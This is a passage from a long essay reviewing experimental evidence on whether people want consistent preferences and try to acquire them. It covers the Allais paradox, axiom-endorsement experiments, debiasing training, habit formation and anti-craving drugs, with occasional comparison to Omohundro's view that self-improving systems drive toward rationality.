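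The rickshaw drivers in Schilbach's trial come closest to fitting the unwillingness explanation. They gave up money to stay sober during the day but drank as much as before overall, as one would expect of people who wanted to protect their working hours but not to give up alcohol. However, the incentives applied only to daytime drinking, so the trial did not test whether the drivers would have accepted a broader commitment.

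All of these contracts bind people without removing the impulses they are trying to resist, so declining one is weak evidence against the drive toward rationality, as it was with Laibson's deadline. Signing is ambiguous too, since some people sign by mistake and others are hiding money from their relatives. The woman who worked in the bar told the researchers she wasn't sure she would take the smoking contract again. Her doubts about risking her savings again are no evidence that she would refuse a treatment that removed the craving.

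## Experiments that show people their own inconsistencies

Choices between gambles are a good way to test whether people want coherent preferences, because someone who has made two conflicting choices only has to change one of them, while a smoker who wants to be consistent has to overcome a craving. Experimenters ask questions that tend to produce conflicting answers, show people the conflict, and let them choose again.

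### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known conflict of this kind in the early 1950s. Imagine drawing one of 100 numbered tickets, with these prizes:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

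Allais expected most people to prefer A to B, because A is certain, but to prefer D to C. As *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* explains, the second pair is just the first pair without an 89 percent chance of $1 million that both gambles shared. With prizes in millions, the two preferences imply:

A over B: 0.11 U(1) > 0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0)

D over C: 0.11 U(1) < 0.10 U(5) + 0.01 U(0)

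(The first line leaves out 0.89 U(1) from both sides, and the second leaves out 0.89 U(0).) No utility function can satisfy both lines. This is true even if a fifth million is worth less to people than the first, as *The Allais Paradox*, an online essay, points out about a similar pair of choices. These preferences violate the independence axiom, which requires that adding the same chance of the same prize to two gambles should not change which one a person prefers.

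The essay's version has smaller prizes. Many people would take $24,000 for certain over a 33 in 34 chance of $27,000, but would take a 33 percent chance of $27,000 over a 34 percent chance of $24,000. These preferences can cost them money. Suppose a woman has a 34 percent chance of getting to make the first choice and has to plan for it in advance. She would pay a dollar to switch from the safe plan to the gamble, because the gamble gives her a 33 percent chance of $27,000 overall. But if she does get to choose, she will want the certain $24,000 and pay another dollar to switch back, like the woman who paid twice to keep her original lunch order.

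Allais thought the preferences were reasonable and the theory was wrong. Someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 has given up a certain million and may regret it for life. Someone who chooses D and wins nothing has much less to regret, because 89 of the 90 tickets that pay nothing under D also pay nothing under C. Leonard Savage, who had extended the expected utility theorem, made the same choices as most people when Allais put similar questions to him. He then worked through the problem ticket by ticket, changed his mind about the second pair, and concluded that he had "corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck, *When Choices Are Mistakes*, 2022).

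Carelessness doesn't fully explain the pattern. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues developed a method for separating preferences from random error, and found that the pattern reflects systematic preferences in both versions of the paradox. But how often it appears depends a lot on how experimenters ask. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022) reviews 14,909 observations of choices like those in the $24,000 version and finds the effect more often when the prizes are large and hypothetical.

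### Arguing with participants

If Savage was right, other people should also change their minds once they see the problem clearly. Kenneth MacCrimmon tested this in 1968 by giving people decisions that tended to make them violate rules of rational choice, discussing the violations with them, and letting them revise their choices. His work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. Transitivity is the rule that Omohundro's traveller between Memphis, New York and Chicago breaks. However, participants may find it hard to disagree with an expert on rational choice.

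In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky showed people who had violated independence an argument for following it, and people who had followed it an argument for Allais's position. Few changed their choices. The study had only 29 participants, and their choices were hypothetical.

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that two larger recent experiments confirm the result. In one, 147 people chose between gambles for real money. Of the 60 who violated independence, 32 switched to following it after reading Savage's argument. But 33 of the 87 who had followed it switched to violating it after reading Allais's, so the overall rate of violations stayed at about 41 percent.

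The kind of violation did change. At first, about as many people made the reverse of Allais's choices (B and C) as made Allais's own. Afterwards, 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the reverse, which nobody had defended. Participants seem to have wanted choices they could justify, and either argument was enough for many of them.

### Choosing a rule before choosing gambles

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to know which axioms people would endorse before anyone tried to persuade them. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and explained six axioms using pictures in which coloured circles stood for gambles. For each axiom, participants decided whether to have it determine a future choice or to make that choice themselves. For example, a participant who accepted transitivity and later chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than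 C.

Participants then answered 33 questions about gambles with prizes of up to $30. Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected these questions because they tend to produce violations. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

The last three columns of the table show what people did about the conflicts. They omit a few cases, mostly ones where people made changes but remained inconsistent.

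| Rule | Accepted the rule | Broke it after accepting it | Changed the gambles | Dropped the rule | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency: make the same choice every time | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
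| Branch independence: if two gambles share a part, changing that part should not matter | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Dominance: pick the gamble with better chances of reaching every prize level | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Participants changed their gambles to fit the rule in 47 percent of all 468 conflicts and dropped the rule in 13 percent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

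Accepting a rule did not help people follow it. People who accepted a rule broke it in 30 percent of the relevant questions, compared with 24 percent for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. They had accepted the rules less than an hour earlier, so they probably hadn't forgotten them. More likely, they didn't notice that the rules applied to the gambles in front of them.

### Whether participants were following a hint

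Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered participants the opposite of each rule, to check whether people were accepting rules because a researcher offered them or to save themselves the effort of choosing. Under the opposite of transitivity, for example, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Participants accepted these absurd rules only about 11 percent of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything. When their choices conflicted with an absurd rule, they were more likely to drop the rule (35 percent) than to change their choices to fit it (20 percent).

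The evidence is weaker for independence, the axiom at issue in the Allais paradox. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a second experiment online with 500 people, of whom 75 percent accepted independence and 25 percent accepted its opposite. When people's choices between gambles broke a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it in 31 percent of cases, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. These revisions are therefore not evidence that independence itself appeals to people.

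The revisions were also not concentrated among the most reflective participants. Participants who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection changed their gambles to fit the independence rule in 36 percent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 percent. Those who scored above average did each about equally often. One participant reported finding the choices that broke the rule the hardest to make, and switching them all to follow it. People who are unsure which gamble is better may welcome any rule that settles the question.

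Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data for each axiom separately, giving more equal weight to participants who had broken a rule once and those who had broken it several times. They found that people corrected their gambles significantly more often for the real rule than for its opposite in only two cases, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For consistency, so few people had accepted the opposite rule that the comparison is not very informative.

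They then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using only the rule about irrelevant alternatives. This time 78 percent accepted the rule, but 51 percent accepted its opposite. Many were evidently confused or inattentive, like the gym members who signed up for opposite contracts. People who had broken the real rule still corrected a larger share of their violations than people who had broken the opposite rule, but the averages were only 21 and 7 percent, compared with about 71 and 17 percent in the original laboratory data.

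Bayle and colleagues suggest that people who violate independence are rejecting it. They also suggest that independence, branch independence and dominance are hard to apply because they involve combinations of gambles, so people may not recognize their violations even when someone points them out. A better tool for following independence might help people who can't see what it requires, but people who reject it don't need one. The rate of revision alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

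### People who break the rules on purpose

Absurd rules may also make sensible ones look more attractive than they would alone. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) left out the absurd rules and tested four of the others on 237 people in Bonn. They called the rules "choice assistants" to avoid implying that anyone ought to follow them. Acceptance ranged from 83 percent for dominance to 40 percent for branch independence.

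They also chose gambles that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one question, both gambles offered a 20 percent chance of €30, but the first offered a 42 percent chance of €9 and the second only 38 percent. The first gamble was therefore better by the dominance rule. But one random number determined both payoffs, and the display showed that for some numbers the first gamble would pay nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who hated the thought of missing that €30 might choose the second gamble.

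Everyone reviewed all of their choices, including those that followed the rules. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person then corrected the gambles and accepted the rule, and as deliberate if the person kept violating the rule and did not want its help. Of the 240 cases that fitted one of these descriptions, 70 percent were deliberate. The deliberate share was 45 percent for dominance, 73 percent for transitivity, 75 percent for consistency and 91 percent for branch independence.

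Much of the apparent conflict with Nielsen and Rehbeck's result comes from who is included. Nielsen and Rehbeck examined revisions only by people who had accepted a rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the deliberate share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule, to 43 percent for transitivity. Leaving out people who had not accepted a rule makes violations look more like mistakes.

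Including them also has a drawback, because a participant who declined a rule, broke it and then changed nothing counted as a deliberate violator, even if she was just tired or preferred to choose for herself. She counted as having made a mistake only if she went back and changed her gambles. Herweg and colleagues considered whether fatigue could explain their result. They point out that 29 percent of deliberate violators changed their minds about the rule during the experiment, which suggests some thought, but the other 71 percent did not.

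Another 112 people saw the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, and none of them violated dominance. With the original displays, 52 percent had done so at least once. The plain lists may have prevented violations by making the better gamble obvious. But they also hid which prizes went together, which removed any reason to fear regret, and that may be why nobody chose the worse gamble. For the other three rules, most of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify were still deliberate with the plain lists.

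### Failed consistency or considered preference

Someone who corrects a violation of transitivity probably wanted to be consistent and hadn't noticed that she wasn't. The experimenters helped her see the inconsistency by putting her choices side by side. Such corrections support the inability and unawareness explanations. They are also encouraging for Omohundro, because he expects a self-improving system to make these comparisons for itself.

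People who stand by their Allais choices may not be inconsistent. The two inequalities contradict each other only if U(0) has the same value in both. If winning nothing after giving up a guaranteed million is worse than winning nothing in a long shot, then U(0) is lower in the first inequality than in the second, and both can be true. Such a person has coherent preferences about money and regret together, with no inconsistency to repair. An AI system that felt no regret would not have this reason to make the same choices.

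This defence needs independent evidence of regret, since otherwise it could excuse any pair of choices. For example, people who fear regret should find A even more attractive if choosing it means they will never find out whether B would have paid them $5 million.

The hardest cases for the drive toward rationality are the 37 percent of conflicts in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment that people left alone while still endorsing the rule. These people had been told about the fault and could correct it in seconds, but they had little to gain. Their payment could depend on either the original or the revised answer to any of 18 rules (including the absurd ones and some meaningless ones) and 33 gambling questions, so a single revision had at most about a 1 percent chance of affecting it. If the better gamble was worth a dollar more, correcting the choice was worth about a cent. People also left more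 conflicts alone as the session went on, especially in a version that gave them more conflicts to review. The low payoff is enough to explain much of this, though that explanation would be less convincing if people behaved the same way with a month's salary at stake.

Correcting a choice in the laboratory is also much easier than changing a disposition. The experimenters found the conflicts, explained them and provided a way to fix them. They did not retest participants later with new gambles to see whether they committed fewer violations. Even letting a rule choose is closer to binding oneself than to repairing one's judgment, because the rule replaces that judgment in one decision without improving it.

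Gambles also lack the temptation that makes present bias hard to correct. The researchers who tested 147 people on independence report similar results from an experiment on constant discounting, the principle that present bias violates. Hearing the arguments did not make people follow the principle more often overall. Some may have thought it reasonable to give the present a little extra weight.

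## Trials of rationality training and habit formation

Training in decision making is supposed to change how people choose in general, and researchers can test this by giving them new problems weeks or years later. If the training works, it is closer to repair than a commitment contract is, because people keep what they have learned and don't need anyone to enforce it.

Early attempts to train people to reason better had poor results. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) reports that people who learned to reason better about one kind of problem often failed to notice when an unfamiliar problem called for the same reasoning. Longer training did help, since students who took statistics courses used what they had learned on everyday problems. Morewedge and colleagues wanted to know whether training that lasted an hour or less could help at all.

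### Games and videos that reduce bias

A research agency of the US intelligence services paid for two experiments on six biases that it thought affected its analysts. The first experiment covered confirmation bias (looking for evidence that supports what one already believes), the fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by a person's character when the situation explains it) and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others). The second covered anchoring on the first figure one considers, judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, and assuming that others think and feel as one does.

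Participants in Pittsburgh took a test of three biases, then either watched a half-hour video or played a computer game for about an hour. The video defined the biases, acted them out and suggested remedies, such as considering other explanations. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions on limited evidence. After each level, they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on further problems with immediate feedback. Everyone took a second version of the test straight afterwards and a third version online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second.

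| Experiment | Training | Fall in bias score straight afterwards | Fall in bias score at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Game | 46% | 35% |
| First | Video | 19% | 20% |
| Second | Game | 32% | 24% |
| Second | Video | 26% | 19% |

These are large and lasting gains for so little training. But neither experiment had an untrained group, so practice with the tests may account for some of the improvement. About a fifth of the people who finished the laboratory session did not complete the follow-up. The evidence that the game worked better than the video is stronger, at least in the first experiment, because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other. Four of the six authors had helped make the first game, though independent analysts checked the results.

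The comparison also bears on the unawareness explanation. Immediately after the training, people who had watched the video were better than the game players at recognizing the biases and telling them apart (they scored 69 out of 100 in the first experiment, against 59), but they were also more biased. Knowing about a bias evidently reduces it less than practising on one's own mistakes does, although the games were also longer and taught some extra rules of logic.

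In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave 40 minutes of training to a group of master's students and to more than half of the analysts who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for one European government. Confirmation bias and the bias blind spot fell in both groups, but again the people who became readier to admit bias were not especially likely to become less biased. This experiment also had no untrained group, and the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions after the training.

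### An unannounced test

A common objection to such results is that people use their training only when they know someone is testing them. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, tried to avoid this problem. They offered the game about the missing neighbour to 318 graduate business students in Paris, and all but two signed up. In one of their ordinary classes, the students had to decide whether a motor racing team should start a race, knowing that its engine sometimes failed. Nobody told them that the exercise was connected to the game.

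The exercise imitates the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine failed in past races, and no clear pattern appears. Students have to compare it with a second graph, of the races without failures, to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold on race day. Someone who already leans towards racing can easily stop at the first graph.

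In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 58.8 percent of the 182 students who had already played the training game chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the 108 who had not. This is a 19 percent reduction, as the journal's abstract states, although the accepted manuscript gives 29 percent.

Students picked their own dates for the game, so the ones who played early may already have been better decision makers. To check this, Sellier and colleagues looked only at the 50 students who played within a day of the exercise, before or after it. The difference was even larger in this group, where 50 percent of trained students chose to race, against 86 percent of untrained students. This makes self-selection a less likely explanation. It is less clear how long the effect lasted. Students who had played six or seven weeks earlier chose to race 63 percent of the time, but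 there were only 57 of them, so their difference from the untrained students could be due to chance.

Most of the trained students still made the worse choice. The exercise also tested one of the biases the game had taught them to avoid, so the training carried over to a new setting but not necessarily to other reasoning errors.

### A semester of practice

Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants probably broke rules they had accepted because they didn't notice that the rules applied. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, tested a semester-long university class that works on this difficulty. Students begin with a case so easy that they can see the right rule for themselves. In one such case, a person may choose any of three envelopes, finds $5 in the first and takes it without looking in the others. The students commit to the rule that one should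 compare an option with its alternatives. For the rest of the semester, the teacher mixes in harder cases and reminds students of their commitment when they miss one. Each rule comes with a jingle, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses", which means that extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

Bishop and colleagues compared 113 students in this class with 284 in other philosophy classes. The students read short arguments and rated how much reason the facts gave for the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). One argument appealed to sunk costs, which are money or effort already spent that can't be recovered. The trained students' rating of it fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the others' stayed at about 5.5. Training also had large effects on ratings of arguments that inferred causes from correlations, ignored regression to the mean or overlooked alternatives.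 It had no clear effect on the gambler's fallacy, but few students had fallen for it to begin with. Ratings of two reasonable arguments hardly changed, so the trained students had not simply become harder to convince.

Sixteen months later, 94 of the students answered new questions. The trained students rated a sunk-cost argument at 1.9, while the others rated it at 4.2. The two groups rated a causal argument at 3.4 and 5.0, still a substantial difference.

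This study followed people for longer than any trial described so far, but only 28 of those 94 students had taken the class. Students had chosen their own classes, and one author had taught the trained group, who may have recognized the format of the questions. It is also easier to give a sunk-cost argument a low rating on a questionnaire than to abandon one's own project after three years of work.

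The typical effect is much smaller. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. In the trials that measured how often students committed biases, training reduced them by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the average trained student ahead of about 60 percent of untrained students. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of producing distorted results, and it is not yet known whether the gains extend beyond the classroom. The University of Queensland's news release about the review, *Change my mind* (2025), describes erroneous thinking as reversible with training, which is too strong a claim for an effect of this size.

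### Training forecasters

Forecasting gives a better test of practical judgment, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited volunteers to forecast political events in a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. The team randomly chose some volunteers to take a training module of less than an hour, which taught habits such as checking how often similar events had happened before.

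The tournaments used Brier scores, which in their simplest version are the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 70 percent to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and one who gives it 40 percent scores 0.36. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Welton Chang and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent over the control group.

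The gain is modest, but the training was short, and the forecasters were randomly assigned and had to apply it to a wide range of real questions. However, the gain concerns only one half of the expected utility formula. Better forecasts bring a person's probabilities closer to the truth but don't make her preferences more coherent, so someone who predicts elections well can still put off her tax return every year.

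### Does general rationality training bring success?

Other trainers aim to improve rationality as a whole. Much of this effort grew up around Less Wrong, a website where people study cognitive biases and try to overcome them. Scott Alexander, one of its best-known contributors, doubted early on that studying formal techniques brought much extra practical benefit to an intelligent person who already knew some science. He granted in *Extreme Rationality* (2009) that ordinary good sense is very valuable. When another member asked readers to list what they had gained from the techniques, only a handful answered, and most of their gains were not very practical.

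Alexander's main explanation was weakness of will. He compared success to a chemical reaction short of one ingredient, where adding more of the others makes no difference. "Rational decisions are practically useless without the willpower to carry them out", he wrote, and he admitted that he was writing the post after deciding to spend the time studying. He also thought that most people already reason well enough about matters that affect them directly, and that much skill is intuitive, so explicit theory helps about as much as calculus helps a pool player. Success also depends on many other things, from social skills to height. He guessed that its correlation with advanced rationality was about 0.1, which would account for 1 percent of the differences in success between people.

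The first reply under his post lists mistakes that intelligent people make all the time and could avoid with little willpower. People train for years for a better-paid job without looking up what it pays or how likely they are to get it. They try to persuade others by explaining what they want. They decide they are bad at something and stop learning. This is a fair answer to the point about willpower. It shows that there is something to gain, but not whether training gets people to stop making these mistakes.

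The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that grew out of the same community, later tried to find out. *2015 Longitudinal Study*, by Dan Keys, surveyed people shortly before a four-day CFAR workshop and again about a year afterwards. Of the 196 who answered the first survey, 135 answered the second. They reported being happier (by 0.19 standard deviations), more conscientious (0.24) and more effective in their approach to projects (0.45). They also reported finding a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before the workshop. Their income and working hours did not change.

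The study had no control group, which matters for results such as romantic satisfaction. This rose mainly because the share of participants in a relationship went from 58 to 67 percent, but their average age was 27, and some would surely have found partners without a workshop. Keys points out that happiness does not normally rise during people's twenties, and that people who answered the second survey later had not improved more than those who answered it sooner. He also considers whether people sign up when their lives are going unusually badly and would have recovered anyway. His evidence against this includes a poll of five CFAR staff members, who did not think it was true.

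Nearly all the gains are self-reported. Keys advises giving less weight to answers about planning for obstacles and finding emotions helpful, because the workshop teaches people that these are good things. Those answers showed some of the largest improvements. A randomized trial in 2012 had also found gains in emotional stability and confidence about solving problems, but it measured many outcomes in few people, so some gains could be due to chance.

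The survey does not show whether the workshops made people less biased. Keys included four tests of reasoning and gave each one to half the participants before the workshop and to the other half after it, so that nobody answered the same question twice. This made the groups so small that on three of the tests the bias did not show up reliably even before the training. On the fourth, a logic puzzle, correct answers rose from 34 to 43 percent, which could be due to chance.

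CFAR (2017) judged that 159 of its 894 former participants were on course to do more good because of their contact with the organization, for example by changing careers or giving money away. About half of the former participants had not answered the survey, and CFAR's own staff made the judgments. Even if the judgments are accurate, they are about what people chose to do with their lives, and people can change that a great deal without becoming more consistent.

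So far the evidence fits Alexander's view fairly well. A year is a short time for income to respond, though, and people may reasonably value feeling less stuck even if they earn no more.

### Plans and habits that need less willpower

If people lack willpower, they may do better with methods that use less of it. One of these is the if-then plan, which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls an implementation intention. Someone who only intends to exercise more has to notice a suitable moment, decide to use it and then begin, and present bias can lead her to put it off when she decides. With an if-then plan, she chooses a cue and a response in advance: if it is Tuesday and she has closed her laptop, then she will put on her running shoes. The cue reminds her of the response, and she can start without reconsidering whether to go. Present bias then affects fewer of her decisions, even though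 her β is unchanged.

In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of if-then plans and found that the plans improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. CFAR also teaches the technique. Keys mentions earlier research in which it was less helpful to people who felt pressure to meet others' extremely high standards.

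After enough repetitions in the same setting, an action becomes a habit. The setting then prompts the action, and a person no longer needs to remember a plan. Brian Galla and Angela Duckworth argue in *More Than Resisting Temptation* (2015) that self-controlled people do so well because of such habits. In six studies with 2,274 participants, people with more self-control had stronger habits for activities like studying and exercising, and these habits accounted for part of the connection between self-control and good results. Such people seem to spend less effort resisting temptation. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that anyone who acquired the habits would do equally well.

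Habits fall between binding oneself and repairing the conflict in one's preferences. A student who studies at the same desk every evening may still prefer television whenever she stops to think about it. She behaves consistently because she rarely stops to think, and if she moves to a new flat, the old conflict may come back.

Forming the habit is the difficult part. In *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (2021), Katherine Milkman and colleagues simultaneously tested 54 four-week programs to encourage exercise, designed by thirty scientists, on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. The programs used reminders, small payments and similar encouragement, without the large penalties of the gym commitment contracts. During the four weeks, 45 percent of the programs significantly increased weekly gym visits, by between 9 and 27 percent. The most successful program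 offered a tiny extra reward for coming back after a missed workout.

Only 8 percent of the programs, or about four of them, had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. With so many programs, one or two would probably show such an effect by chance. Small lasting effects could have gone undetected, and the programs that had worked at first retained a share of their effect similar to what earlier researchers had found. Still, most of these programs evidently failed to create a strong habit. Outside judges also could not predict which programs would work best, so a gym member choosing a method for herself would have had little basis for her choice.

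### Changing one's personality on purpose

In *Changing Personality Traits With the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention* (2021), Mirjam Stieger and colleagues tested whether a phone coaching app could help people change their personalities. Their 1,523 participants each chose a trait to change, such as becoming more conscientious, and used the app for three months. A randomly chosen group waited a month before starting, and reported less change during that month than those who had begun coaching. Over the whole program, participants who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of 0.52 standard deviations, and those who wanted less of one reported a decrease of 0.58.

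Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases, though they put them at 0.35. They did not reliably notice the decreases. The changes were still present three months after the coaching ended, but by then every participant had used the app, so no comparison group remained.

This is some of the best evidence that ordinary people can deliberately change a general disposition. A more conscientious person will probably carry out more of her plans, whatever they are about. But the participants were volunteers who already knew how they wanted to change. The app did not have to resolve a conflict between two parts of a person that wanted different things, which Schelling thought was the real difficulty.

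### How far the gains spread

The first of the two games had the broadest effect in any of the bias trials. Morewedge and colleagues measured six forms of confirmation bias, but the game covered only three. Eight weeks later, players had improved at least as much on the forms it left out as on those it covered. They must have retained something more general than three separate techniques, unless they had just become used to the tests.

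The gains probably don't spread much further than that. Expert training lasts far longer than any of these programs, yet Morewedge and colleagues cite several cases in which its benefits stay within the expert's field. Weather forecasters judge the chance of rain very accurately but are overconfident about general knowledge. Doctors, like untrained patients, prefer different treatments depending on whether they hear survival rates or the equivalent death rates. The risk analysts are a partial exception, since they showed less confirmation bias than the students even on questions outside their field. Experience may have taught them this, or governments may pick analysts who already reason that way.

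None of these trials showed that training made people's preferences more consistent with one another overall. A student who has learned to ignore sunk costs might be just as present-biased as before, but the researchers did not check for this. Keys came closest by testing whether people's preferences depended on how he asked for them, but that was one of the tests that too few people answered.

Of the four explanations, inability fits these results best. Nearly all the Paris students volunteered when the school offered free training, and people improved most when the training included practice and feedback, as one would expect if they had lacked good tools. Unawareness is less convincing here than it was for the gym contracts, because teaching people about their biases helped them less than letting them practise. Low payoff may explain why few people seek out such training. Bishop and colleagues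 describe their class as expensive, and if Alexander is right that most people reason well enough where it matters to them, a semester is a lot of time to spend on improving their reasoning elsewhere.

These trials are a weak test of whether people are unwilling to become more rational. A student gives up nothing she cares about when she stops letting sunk costs influence her decisions, so she has no reason to resist the lesson. Exercise, by contrast, sets one wish against another, and most of the gains from it faded within weeks. This could be because people did not really want the habit or because four weeks was too short to form it.

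Omohundro expected a self-improving system to search its whole design for faults. But people who train themselves seem to correct one fault at a time, usually after someone else has found it and written the exercises. Even the most successful class taught its students only a handful of rules, and the students needed a semester to learn when to use them.

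## Drugs and other stronger means of changing oneself

Unlike a contract or a course in reasoning, a drug can act directly on a craving. If the inability explanation is right and people stay inconsistent because they lack good tools, we would expect them to accept such drugs, keep taking them and stick to their plans better. Disulfiram makes drinking unpleasant, so it deters drinking much as a fine would. Naltrexone and the new weight-loss drugs weaken the craving itself, which comes closer to repairing the inconsistency.

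### Making people afraid to drink

Disulfiram blocks an enzyme that the body uses to break down alcohol. When people drink while taking it, a by-product called acetaldehyde builds up, and they usually flush, vomit and feel their hearts race. The drug does not change their desire to drink.

*Disulfiram Efficacy in the Treatment of Alcohol Dependence* (Skinner, Lahmek and colleagues, 2014) combined 22 randomized trials covering 2,414 patients, most of them men. Patients on disulfiram did better than the comparison groups by an average of 0.58 standard deviations on measures such as staying abstinent. The benefit was 0.70 standard deviations in open trials, where patients knew which treatment they were getting, but only 0.01 in blinded trials, where patients on an inactive treatment could also believe they were taking disulfiram. Fear of the reaction to alcohol apparently keeps people from drinking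 whether or not their pill would cause one.

The benefit also depended on supervision. It was 0.82 when a relative, a friend or the clinic's staff made sure that patients took the drug. Without supervision it was significantly smaller, at 0.26, and could be due to chance. In the largest trial, 605 men treated at US veterans' medical centres were left to take their pills unsupervised for a year. Only 20 percent of those who finished had taken them reliably, and about 19 percent of the men stayed abstinent with or without disulfiram. A man who wants to drink can stop taking the pills, so disulfiram works as a commitment device only if somebody else helps make sure he takes it.

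Some of this evidence is poor. Six of the 22 trials met none of the six quality criteria that Skinner and colleagues applied, and a few trials with bad results may never have been published. Supervision also brings company and encouragement, which could help on their own. Disulfiram still did better in eight of the ten trials that supervised both groups.

Some people want to be bound in this way. Of the 158 patients who refused to take part in one small trial, 63 did so because they wanted disulfiram and did not want to risk being assigned to the other group. Unless these patients were trying to satisfy a spouse or an employer, they probably wanted to restrain their later selves, like the rickshaw drivers who gave up money for an incentive to stay sober.

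### Weakening the craving

Naltrexone blocks the brain's opioid receptors, which makes alcohol less rewarding. *Alcohol Use Disorder*, a review of medications for problem drinking, describes a combined analysis of 53 trials with 9,140 patients, in which naltrexone made a return to heavy drinking less likely but had a smaller effect on whether people drank at all. In an earlier analysis, it reduced heavy drinking more among people who were not aiming for complete abstinence. This makes sense because the drug takes away some of the pleasure of drinking without making it unpleasant.

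Naltrexone has modest effects on drinking. According to *Management of alcohol use disorder in patients with chronic liver disease*, doctors have to treat about 12 people with the drug to prevent one from returning to heavy drinking, and about 20 to prevent one from drinking at all. Patients taking naltrexone were also more likely to stop treatment because of side effects than those taking a placebo.

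When Skinner and colleagues combined nine open trials comparing disulfiram, which only punishes drinking, with naltrexone, which reduces the craving, disulfiram did better by 0.77 standard deviations. In one of these trials, which followed 100 men for a year, 82 percent of those on disulfiram avoided a relapse, compared with 42 percent of those on naltrexone. Patients and researchers knew who was taking which drug, and most of the trials supervised their patients, which suits disulfiram especially well. Even so, a drug that strictly binds a person can evidently help more than one that only weakly reduces the craving.

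GLP-1 weight-loss drugs, such as semaglutide (sold as Wegovy), are stronger. They suppress appetite and slow the emptying of the stomach, which could help someone keep to a plan. Suppose that skipping a snack causes a woman 10 units of hunger now and brings her 12 units of health later, and that her β, the weight she gives future outcomes relative to present ones, is 0.7. A day ahead, she compares 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 with 0.7 × 10 = 7 and plans to skip the snack. When the time comes, she compares 8.4 with the full 10 and eats the snack. If the drug reduces her hunger to 8, she skips it as planned.

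The drug has removed one conflict, but her β is still 0.7, so she is as likely as before to put off her tax return. Semafor's *GLP-1 use reaches new high in US* (2026) mentions a small trial in which GLP-1 drugs also helped to treat alcohol abuse. If larger trials confirm this, one drug could reduce two temptations, though it would still be far from a general remedy.

The change is also temporary. *Transforming Care* explains that when people stop taking the drugs, their hunger can increase and their "food noise" (persistent thoughts about eating) can return, which makes it hard to keep the weight off. *Discontinuation and Reinitiation of Dual-Labeled GLP-1 Receptor Agonists Among US Adults* notes that trials suggest people must stay on the drugs for lasting effects. A woman who wants to keep the benefit therefore has to decide repeatedly to continue.

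### Who takes the weight-loss drugs

In a 2026 Gallup survey, 15 percent of US adults said they had tried GLP-1 drugs for weight loss (Witters, 2026, *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High*). Semafor reports that 11 percent were taking them at the time, up from 3 percent in 2024. The adult obesity rate fell from 39.9 percent in 2022 to 36.4 percent in 2026, although the survey can't show how much of the decline was due to the drugs.

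In YouGov's *Weight Loss Drugs* (2026), a survey of 1,103 US adults, only 28 percent were very or somewhat interested in taking semaglutide to lose weight if it were available to them, and 48 percent were not interested at all. These figures include people who don't want to lose weight, so they don't show how many of those who do would refuse the drug. Fear of harm probably also lowers interest, since 40 percent thought the drug was unsafe and 32 percent thought it was safe. People who refuse it because they think it is dangerous aren't defending their inconsistency.

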